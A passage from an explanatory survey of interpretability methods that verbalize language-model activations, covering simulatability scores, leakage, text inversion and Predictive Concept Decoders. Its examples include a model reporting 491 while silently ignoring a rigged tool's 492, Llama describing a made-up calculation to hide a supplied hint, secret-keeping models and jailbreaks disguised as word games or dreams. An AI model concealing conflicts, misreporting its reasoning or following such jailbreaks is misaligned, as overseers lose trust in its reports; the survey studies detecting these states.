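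In the original study, the simulator was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict the outputs, randomly removing the input or the explanation so that it learned to work with either one alone. One dataset had multiple-choice questions about common sense. In the other, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations came from people and from four kinds of model:

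| Source of the explanations | Common sense: accuracy with explanation | Common sense: LAS | Sentence pairs: accuracy with explanation | Sentence pairs: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
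| Model that answers and explains independently | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

On the common-sense task, the simulator was most accurate when given explanations from the model that answers first, but the adjusted score for those explanations was about zero. In the last row, accuracy on sentence pairs was 93.7%, even though the explanations that didn't reveal the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Crowd workers' ratings could not replace the adjustment, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

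### Where the adjustment goes wrong

Good explanations often reveal the answer. The human explanations leaked it about 85% of the time on common sense and 97% on sentence pairs, by T5's estimate. So the non-leaking group can be very small, yet it still determines half of the score. In the 100-item example, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group would raise the adjusted score from 10 to 15, while one more in the leaking group would raise it to only about 10.6.

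The split also depends on the simulator. Three of the researchers acted as the simulator in place of T5 on 600 items. They could name the output from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large lowered the score of the human explanations on sentence pairs from 4.3 to −1.1. Chance affects the split too. If the only options are train and taxi, a simulator that gets no information from a verbalization will still guess right half the time, and those items will count as leaking.

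A more basic problem is that the adjustment limits the reward for leakage without removing it. Suppose a verbalizer names the answer in the 90 leaking items, which raises the number correct there from 54 to 90, or by 40 percentage points, and has no effect on the other ten. Its adjusted score is (40 + 0)/2 = 20, twice that of the verbalizer in the first example. If it named the answer in all 100 items, there would be no non-leaking group and the score would be undefined.

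Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found both problems on StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions described earlier. One question was about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists relevant facts, for example that horses are bigger than people. They compared such facts with a sentence that merely merges the question with its answer, and with the bare statement "The answer is True":

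| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer merged | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The three scores have different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Leakage-adjusted simulatability ranks the empty restatement above the facts.

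REV, which Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) introduced in *REV*, tries to count only what an explanation adds to such a restatement. If b is the restatement, r the explanation and y the output, then

REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

But b already contains the answer, so r may add little to it. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the bare answer scored highest on REV.

In their own method, RORA, a small model first finds the words in the explanations that reveal the answer. A second model rewrites these words to suit each possible answer, and the simulator learns to ignore whatever changes between versions. RORA ranked the four explanations sensibly, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changed their score. However, researchers have to train several models for each dataset.

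Jiang and colleagues argue that the simpler correction of deleting the words that state the answer doesn't work, because the leak and the real content are usually hard to separate. For example, deleting "taxi" from the verbalization "No train runs early enough, so the user needs a taxi" leaves a reason that still implies the taxi, and deleting the reason as well removes what we wanted to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids the problem by using only explanations made up of parts of the input, but a verbalizer that writes new text can't do this.

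Verbalizations also make the explanation-only prediction harder to interpret because they often describe the prompt. A simulator given only "User asks whether to take a train or taxi to a 6:40 a.m. flight" may work out the answer from the restated question. Leakage-adjusted simulatability would count this item as leaking, although the text contains neither the answer nor a reason for it. A separate check for whether the text names the answer is therefore useful.

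### Foresight and the next token

When an explanation of an activation states the answer, its value depends on where the activation came from. An activation just before an output word usually encodes that word. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, and Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that it shows only the next token the model will write. If the reply so far is "I'd take a", a verbalizer that writes "taxi" adds little to what the logit lens would show. Writing "taxi" at the question mark, before the reply has begun, is more informative because the next-token probabilities there probably don't show it.

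NLAs are especially likely to state the next token because the prompt for their warm-start texts required the last item in each list to describe the very end of the text and its immediate constraints. An easy first check is to remove the last paragraph of each verbalization before giving it to the simulator.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies shows why token position matters. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. The NLA's text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed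 the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They could not have distinguished between these two explanations from the verbalization at the answer alone.

Several controls help to separate foresight from a restated output:

- **Earlier positions.** Testers can take activations at increasing distances from the output and compare the verbalizer with the model's own next-token probabilities at each one. The simulator should see the transcript only up to that point.
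- **Delayed behavior.** The simulator predicts something that the next few words don't settle, such as the recommendation at the end of a long reply. Bauer and colleagues built training questions on this principle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first.
- **Edited inputs.** Testers can use the counterfactual test described earlier. The simulator has the original answer even without the explanation, so repeating it adds nothing.
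- **Redaction.** Testers remove the answer words and measure how much uplift is left. They have to remove every option, because if only "taxi" is missing, the gap gives it away.
- **An explanation-only simulator.** If it does as well as a simulator that also has the conversation, the text probably states the answer or repeats enough of the prompt to work it out.

None of these controls is sufficient alone. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) combined several in a small experiment. In the prompt, a user who wants to wash a car says that the car wash is 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo took activations from 22 replies at five points before the recommendation and asked an activation oracle whether the model would recommend walking or driving.

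Immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 replies. On activations from unrelated prompts it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so a general preference for the word can't explain the result. Copying the word from the activations' tokens can't explain it either, because the oracle answered "walk" for five of the eight spans Jo tested that included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk".

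However, the oracle's answer predicted the recommendation poorly. It answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking, but also for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. It was right at most 11 times out of 22, while a simulator that always predicted "walk" would have been right 16 times. Jo suggests that the model tends to recommend walking by default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides this late. Alternatively, the oracle, itself a modified copy of Qwen3-8B, may have recovered the question and given its own usual answer. The timing of the "walk" answers doesn't show which explanation is right. Among the replies that recommended walking, the number of "walk" answers rose from 6 of 16 at the start of the reply to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation, which is not a statistically significant increase.

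Even an output that the model is about to produce can be hard to extract. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked an oracle which number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They caution that the right number may still have ranked high among the oracle's likely answers, since they didn't check the ranking.

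### When the question suggests the answer

An activation oracle can also get the answer from the question. For example, "Is the model about to recommend a taxi?" suggests a plausible reply before the oracle uses the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles from their NLAs and found that simple rewording shifted evaluation scores by about 10 points in either direction. In one test, the target model deliberately gave a poor answer to a harmful request. The neutral question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another version asked whether the assistant had answered this way "out of ethical concern", which gave the oracle a hypothesis it only had to accept.

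Jo found a larger effect in the car-wash experiment. This time the activations included those at the recommendation itself, in 16 replies that recommended walking, and only the question changed:

| Question to the oracle | Answers of "walk" |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

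The last question includes both the right answer and the wrong one. If the oracle had answered "walk" as rarely as it did on unrelated prompts, it would have been right about 3 times, so most of the 11 correct answers probably depended on the activations. The open question may have failed because it was unlike the oracle's training questions, so a failure with one wording is weak evidence that the information is missing.

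The order of the options can matter as well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, another study from 2026, asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then asked again with the two options reversed, and averaged the results. To see what this corrects, let s be the evidence from the activation for one option, d the oracle's constant preference for that word, and b its preference for whichever option comes last. On a log-odds scale, the two orders give

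s + d + b and s + d − b

Averaging over the original and reversed option orders cancels b but leaves s + d. Estimating d requires activations from unrelated prompts, as in Jo's experiment.

A constant preference can also make an oracle look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" by default. On one test of whether a model was being sycophantic, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the oracle ranks the cases, so adding the same d to every case's score leaves it unchanged. They also found that AUROC was much less sensitive to wording than accuracy was.

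Offering the oracle a list of answers raises a different problem, because the list itself is informative. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible reasons why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, and it chose correctly in 66% of 15 cases. Guessing would give 25%, but an ordinary language model that saw only the words at that point, such as "Wait", chose correctly in 47%. The activations therefore added about three correct answers. The fair baseline for any question to an oracle is a model that gets the same question and options but no activations.

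With that baseline in place, a list of candidate answers can reveal information that an open question misses. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models that each kept one of 20 words secret. Without activations, no method could be right more than 5% of the time. When the oracles answered freely, they named the secret word in 22% to 43% of cases. Most of their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. When the researchers compared the probabilities the oracles gave to each of the 20 words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. The question didn't have to contain the candidates for this comparison, so it couldn't favor one of them. But this method requires a list of candidates, which someone looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

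An NLA avoids cues of this kind because nobody asks it about a particular property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes its unprompted statements stronger evidence. In one of the conversations where Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's text mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most obvious hint of Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have answered yes just because the question made it plausible.

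## Checking that the information came from the target model

A verbalization can get undeserved credit even if it doesn't state the answer. Suppose a verbalizer writes "The flight is too early for the first train" about the airport question, and this helps a simulator predict that the target model will choose the taxi. The verbalizer could have recovered the words "6:40 tomorrow morning" from the activation and added its own knowledge of timetables. In that case, it would have written the same sentence however the target model had processed the question, and anyone who had read the prompt could have written it too.

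### Privileged information

A correct verbalization can therefore restate the input or draw on the verbalizer's own knowledge, and in this example it does both. Researchers call recovering the input from activations "text inversion".

Li and colleagues published the main study of this problem in September 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They call information about a model "privileged" if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting.

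This definition depends on how much prompting the outsider may do. A fact the model learned in training may be absent from one conversation but easy to get by asking the model in another. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes an observer who sees a single context from one who can sample many of the model's choices. Most experiments below test for information missing from the text that produced the activation, even if asking the target model directly would reveal it.

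### Benchmarks that need no activations

Li and colleagues first examined six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. Each task asks for one fact about something in a short text: a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, or a star's constellation. For example, the target model reads a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer has to name the currency.

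They tested Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which is Pan and colleagues' method of training a verbalizer on questions with known answers. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

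| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama, LIT did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions, but worse on foods (0.45 against 0.58). Its advantage on sports could come from its answering style, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. The Patchscopes figures are unreliable, since the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

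The verbalizers never saw the text, so they must have used the activations. But a high score on these tasks shows only that the activations preserve the input well enough for another model to answer from it, not that the target model added anything to it.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages. Given the activations at every token, it reconstructed the input almost word for word and scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. With a single activation, the best score was 13, and the output kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

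An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With text from the full set of activations, its accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's, although it did significantly worse than LIT on the two tasks about athletes. With text from a single activation, it averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes did somewhat better, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer where the activation could be inserted. With one attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

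The experiment shows that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from it. It doesn't show that LIT works this way, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. To find out where a verbalizer's answers come from, researchers need questions that can't be answered from the text and general knowledge alone.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built such questions by inventing people. They made up 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target model on these texts. The verbalizer received no such training. At test time the target model read only "My name is", followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of". Three versions of the dataset differ in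 how much a verbalizer could guess:

- **Original.** The attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- **Shuffled.** The same names have other people's attributes, so Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing. Associations with the name now mislead, but a verbalizer can still guess a popular sport.
- **Fantasy.** The names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

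These are the accuracies for Llama, averaged over the six attributes:

| Version | Name only, no activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row suggests that LIT was mostly using stereotypes about names, although its clear lead over the baseline in the first row would, on its own, suggest that it was reading the target model's knowledge. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled version, mostly on sports and board games, but repeated guessing explains most of that result. When Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times and accepted any correct answer, it scored 0.19 on each of those two attributes, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

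A check on the shuffled version gives the most direct evidence of where the information came from. In 3% of cases, LIT named the country that the target model had learned for a person, and in 94% it named the country from the original version, which the target model had not learned. The verbalizer had apparently recovered the person's name from the activations and then answered from its own associations.

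The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, since its accuracy was between 50% and 92%, depending on the attribute, when the researchers prompted it directly. But it may not represent Gravos Brixuna's favorite sport when it has just read "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A verbalizer whose training data never included the word "Zephyrball" might also fail to write it even if the activation encoded it clearly.

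Li and colleagues investigated both possibilities with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people and at most ten values per attribute. Linear probes trained on the target model's activations for 160 people averaged 0.25 accuracy on the other 40. Guessing among ten equally common values would give 0.10, so the activations seem to contain the facts only weakly, or in a form that a linear probe can't decode. When the researchers also trained the verbalizer on fantasy biographies of people who weren't in the test, LIT's accuracy rose from zero to 0.24, about the same as the probes'.

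Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need the same training data as its target. The training may instead have taught the verbalizer the invented words, which then let it read some facts about people it didn't know. A baseline that always guesses the most common value would be a useful comparison, because with so few values it could score well above 0.10.

The last experiment reverses the roles. The target is an ordinary Llama that was never trained on facts about the fantasy people, but the verbalizer was. A verbalizer that only translated activations would score zero, because the target's activations contain no such facts. LIT scored 0.27 on average and Patchscopes 0.37, so the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer.

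Together, the shuffled and reversed experiments are strong evidence that answers from LIT and Patchscopes can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the target's. They are weaker evidence about verbalizers in general, because the models had only about 8 billion parameters, most of the tests were short factual questions, and the study didn't include activation oracles or NLAs.

### Later tests on facts that the verbalizer lacks

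Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled experiment with activation oracles, using their own set of 100 invented people. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned about these people in training. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. Often only three to five people shared an attribute value, so always guessing the same value would typically be right 3% to 5% of the time. The trained oracles were therefore probably extracting a small amount of information from the activations.

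On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time, but all the training mixtures did about equally well there, so the result can't be credited to the broader training. The best possible score is also unknown. The open target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but fell to near chance when the same questions were asked in yes/no form, which suggests that they had not stored the facts robustly.

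Oracles do much better on the models that keep a word secret. An oracle trained on the original model has learned the word "moon", but not which copy has it as its secret. Karvonen and colleagues used the same prompt for all 20 copies ("This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"), so the prompt could not reveal which copy the activations came from. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva tested on another model did far better, as described earlier.

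NLAs pass a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer for a base model to three copies of that model, each concealing a different word. The verbalizer produced a different answer for each copy. Text inversion can't explain this, because the user's message was identical in all three cases.

These successes contradict the idea that a verbalizer can report only information it already contains. Bersia and Gaintseva's results even suggest the opposite, since their oracles recovered a hidden word poorly when built on the copy trained to hide it. Secret words may be easier than PersonaQA because each copy hides one ordinary word, and its training ties most conversations about the game to that word. The invented people in PersonaQA have six attributes each, and the prompt doesn't ask about any of them.

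Oracles have done poorly on other tests. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem or one with a key fact removed. For example, one version of a swimming pool problem gave the length and width, and the other gave only the floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fit naturally into the model's reasoning in both versions. The oracle received activations from these phrases and had to judge whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 phrases, it gave the same judgment for both versions, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

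The researchers also changed earlier steps in the model's reasoning so that it would stop and reconsider for a different reason. In one case, where the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, they replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit and left the probed text, ". Wait,", unchanged. The oracle's explanation correctly switched to the units digit. But the words "units digit" now came immediately before the probed text, and in every other correct update among the 15 edited cases, the new reason also appeared immediately before it. The oracle was using the activations, but perhaps only to recover the preceding words.

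### A set of controls

The experiments above suggest six controls for distinguishing three explanations of a correct answer: the verbalizer read the target model's own information, it recovered the input and answered from that, or it answered from the question alone.

| Control | Target's own information | Recovered input | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the input text | Well below the verbalizer | About equal | About equal |
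| Ordinary model with text recovered from the activations | Well below the verbalizer | About equal | About equal |
| Verbalizer with random activations, or none | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | No change |
| Same text, activations from a target with different knowledge | Answer follows the new target | No change | No change |
| Verbalizer that lacks the relevant knowledge | No change | Falls, unless the text states the answer | Falls |
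| Cases where target and verbalizer would answer differently | Target's answer | Verbalizer's answer | Verbalizer's answer |

The control that gives an ordinary model the input text is the easiest to run and should come first. If the ordinary model does as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark can't show that the verbalizer conveys anything beyond what can be inferred from the text. The ordinary model should be the same model as the verbalizer and have the same chance to give a short answer, or a difference in style could be mistaken for privileged information. When the verbalizer gets only one activation, it is useful to add a control that uses text recovered from that activation, because the full input gives the ordinary model much more information than the verbalizer has.

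Running a verbalizer without activations shows how much it can answer from the question alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends this as a standard check. They asked an oracle what Qwen3 was hiding about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a modified Qwen3 and knew about the protests. On some of these prompts, it revealed more without activations than with the real ones.

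If a verbalizer's accuracy drops when the activations are replaced with random ones, the verbalizer must be using the activations, but it may be using them only to recover the input. In PersonaQA, for example, random activations would remove the person's name, so LIT's accuracy would collapse even if its answers came from stereotypes about names.

The best control is to change the target model while keeping the text the same. In the airport example, we could train one copy of the target model to recommend the train and another to recommend the taxi. Both copies would read the same question, and the same verbalizer would describe the activation at the question mark. If a simulator could predict from the verbalizations which copy would recommend the train, the information must have come from the copies. We should mix in plenty of ordinary training data, because narrow training can leave unusually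 obvious traces in activations. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues used 90% general chat data to train two of their three sets of secret-keeping models.

Researchers can also construct an activation that no input produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of words in an analogy to produce a vector that should represent the missing word. A verbalizer might name the missing word just because one of the other words suggests it, so the study kept only analogies where the third word's activation alone never led the NLA to name the missing word. The combined vector still led the NLA to name it in 77% to 82% of verbalizations. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to the vector, but not that it reveals anything specific to the target model, since any capable language model knows such analogies.

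A verbalizer that lacks the target's knowledge could not supply that knowledge itself, but it may be worse at reading the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the six fact tasks was between 0.00 and 0.20. Ministral gave Japan, for example, as paella's country of origin. They acknowledge that better training might help. In a separate study described earlier, Li, Guo and colleagues found that models explained a target better the more similar their activations were to the target's. The model best able to read the activations is therefore often the one most likely to know the answer already.

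*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) partly addresses this problem. A small adapter for each target model converts that model's activations into a form that one shared verbalizer can use. The results were competitive with methods in which a model explains its own activations, even across model families. Testers could use such a verbalizer with targets that have information the verbalizer lacks.

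The last control needs no special training. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change what the verbalizer writes. Questions about events between the two models' training cut-offs would be one source of such inputs. Cases where the models agree provide little evidence about where the information came from, because both models would give the same answer.

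The verbalizer's design can also make it easier to trace where information came from. Zhao and colleagues have their verbalizer describe the activation before anyone asks a question, and a separate model then answers from that description. A reader can see which facts were in the description and which the second model added. But the verbalizer can still add its own knowledge to the description, so this design reduces the need for the controls but doesn't eliminate it.

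If a verbalizer fails a control, testers still need to know whether the activation contained the information. The identical judgments on Jakkli and colleagues' neutral phrases could mean that the oracle failed to detect a difference, or that activations on such phrases contain little information about a missing measurement. A probe can help distinguish these explanations. If the probe detects the difference and the verbalizer doesn't, the verbalizer missed information that was present. If the probe also fails, as it nearly did in PersonaQA, the result is inconclusive.

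In a prediction test, the same controls apply to uplift. A simulator predicts the target model's behavior with the real verbalization, then with a description an ordinary model wrote from the input, then with a verbalization of the swapped activations. If all three give the same uplift, the real activations did not improve the prediction.

### When restating the input is useful

A verbalization that only restates the input can still be informative about the target model if it shows which part of the input the model is using. Suppose the model reads a long contract and advises the user to sign, and the verbalization at the start of its reply mentions the price and the delivery date but not the penalty clause. A text-only model could list the same facts from the contract, but the contract alone doesn't show which details the target model still represents when it gives its advice.

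A verbalization that mentions the price but omits the clause wouldn't prove that the model had relied on the price or overlooked the clause. To check, a researcher could delete each passage in turn and see whether the advice changes. The verbalizer would have to predict which passages affect the advice better than a text-only model that was asked which ones ought to matter.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives a small example. Its method proposes concepts and scores each one by how closely the concept's own representation matches the activation, so a phrase doesn't score highly just because it is likely text. A model read two versions of a puzzle about who is youngest, one consistent and one with contradictory statements, and answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. The method found "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction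 between the statements" for the other. A reader could have spotted the contradiction in the puzzle, but couldn't have told from the text that the model had detected it.

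## Training explainers to predict behavior

Most of the verbalizers described so far learned to rebuild an activation or answer questions about a prompt, and researchers tested only afterwards whether the text helped anyone predict what the target model would do. Researchers can instead train the explainer on prediction from the start. Training examples are easy to collect by running the target model and recording its output. However, an explainer trained this way can predict the output well without explaining much about it.

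### Predictive Concept Decoders

The research organization Transluce released *Predictive Concept Decoders* in December 2025, and the paper later appeared at ICML. It describes an explainer with two trained parts, an encoder and a decoder, for a target model that stays fixed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, pretraining on a passage of web text works like this:

1. The target model processes 32 tokens of the passage. The researchers save the layer 15 activations at the last 16.
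2. The encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A second matrix turns these scores back into a vector, which goes into the decoder's input in place of a word's embedding.
4. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a small trainable adapter, predicts the next 16 tokens of the passage.

For an activation a, the vector that reaches the decoder is

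a′ = W₂ · Top16(W₁a + b)

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned. The encoder never receives a question, so it has to pick concepts that help with many possible questions.

The concepts have no names during training. Afterwards, a separate procedure collects the passages that activate each concept most strongly, and a language model describes what those passages have in common. These descriptions are for human readers, and the decoder never receives them.

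The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder gets only the concepts from the user's message and has to choose which gender the model assumes. Training covered 78 attributes, such as employment and marital status, and left out gender and age for the test. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well on these two as LatentQA, which reads whole activations. A decoder that used concepts from a frozen sparse autoencoder did poorly.

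The pretraining task is only loosely a prediction of behavior, because the decoder predicts how the web page actually continued, not what Llama would have written. Training it to match Llama's own next-token probabilities worked slightly worse. A decoder that recovered the passage from the activations could do well on either version, so the text inversion problem from the previous section applies here too.

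### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected concepts

The researchers tested the decoder on three tasks it was not trained on. The first used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse. They disguised each of 50 harmful actions in three ways: as a word game, as one of several unrelated requests, and as the content of a dream. The decoder received concepts from the prompt and had to report what the assistant was thinking about. A judge model counted the answers that named the harmful action. On the dream prompts, the decoder named it 50% of the time, while LatentQA and several ways of asking Llama itself all stayed below 30%. On the word game, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's score. All of these rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best of three question wordings for each method.

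In the test on secret hints, a user asked for a large prime, such as the 9,973rd, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its answer usually described a clever but made-up calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often. It did best without the limit on concepts, and LatentQA did nearly as well. With the limit, the decoder had some success only after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

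But the user's message also told Llama to pretend that it had worked out the answer itself, so Llama was following instructions when it denied using the hint. Some of the decoder's answers repeat this instruction almost word for word, which suggests that the decoder recovered the message. Llama also needed the hint to answer correctly, so the test can't show whether the decoder detected Llama's reliance on the hint or only the hint's presence. Hints that Llama saw and ignored would make a better test.

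The experiment with injected concepts avoids this problem. For each of 58 concepts, such as trees or trumpets, the researchers took the difference between the activations for a passage about the concept and for an unrelated one. They added this difference to the activations for the message "Hi." and asked what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama. The message itself gives no hint of the concept, so the decoder must have used the activations. This shows that the decoder can read an unusual activation, but not that it can predict what the model will do.

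Performance on all three tasks generally improved with more pretraining. The readability of the concepts also rose at first, but it began to level off at around 100 million tokens, even though the decoder's predictions of web text kept improving. To measure readability, the researchers had a model predict from a concept's description where the concept would be active, then correlated the predictions with the true values.

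The prediction objective may be why the scores leveled off. Up to 36 million tokens, the concepts were more readable than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text to rebuild activations. Beyond that, autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook them. When the researchers instead trained autoencoders to preserve the target model's output, the autoencoders' scores also leveled off. The researchers suggest that the prediction objective may be too easy, so the encoder soon has nothing left to learn from it.

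### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025), Li and colleagues trained explainers on three kinds of fact about a target model. The first task is to describe the inputs that activate a given direction in the model's activations. The second is to predict the results of activation patching, the procedure in the earlier Paris and Rome example. The third uses multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

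The researchers checked answers about patching and hints by running the experiment, so the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Descriptions of directions were harder to check. A judge model compared them with existing labels, which were often poor. Among 100 descriptions with the lowest possible score, only about 28 were real mistakes by the explainer, while more than 40 scored low because the label was bad.

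They also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model does. This table gives the share of predictions that were right about both whether the output changed and what it became. The other model is Llama-3.1-8B when the target is Qwen3-8B, and the reverse:

| Target | Prediction | Trained copy of the target | Trained other model | Untrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Effect of patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
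| Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training greatly improved the explainers' predictions, and the copy of the target model outperformed the other explainers in every comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to privileged access to its own internals. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen, like any simulator that resembles its target, can predict the answer by working it out itself.

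A control experiment supports this simpler explanation. When the researchers trained the Qwen explainer on patching without giving it the patched activation, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and it still beat the Llama explainer, which had the activation. More than half of Qwen's lead therefore did not depend on reading the activation.

Explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's, but they needn't be copies of it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for describing its own directions. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77 on the same directions, and Qwen scored 70. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version trained further to follow instructions described the target's directions better than a copy of the target did, by 57 to 43. A developer could therefore train an explainer from a model closely related to the target.

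### The case for end-to-end training

Jacob Steinhardt is a coauthor of both studies. The argument that he and his coauthors make in *Predictive Concept Decoders* has four steps:

1. Many questions about a model's internals have answers that an experiment can check, such as whether switching off certain neurons stops a behavior.
2. Researchers can therefore use these questions to train an assistant on large amounts of data, with no need for people to write explanations.
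3. An assistant that answers them well must have learned something true about the model's internal structure.
4. If the assistant's information has to pass through a form that people can inspect, people can benefit from what it has learned.

This kind of interpretability is appealing because it improves with more computing power. Some researchers want to work out a network's mechanisms piece by piece, which may take too long. Others work only on practical safety problems, which may miss how the parts fit together. An assistant trained on a hard enough task would have to learn about the mechanisms, and people could still judge it by whether its answers are useful.

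Steinhardt and his coauthors compare the encoder to a helper whose job is to make the decoder succeed. If the decoder were a person, the encoder would have to learn concepts that people understand. Using a language model as the decoder is cheaper, but they call it only a very rough proxy for a human reader.

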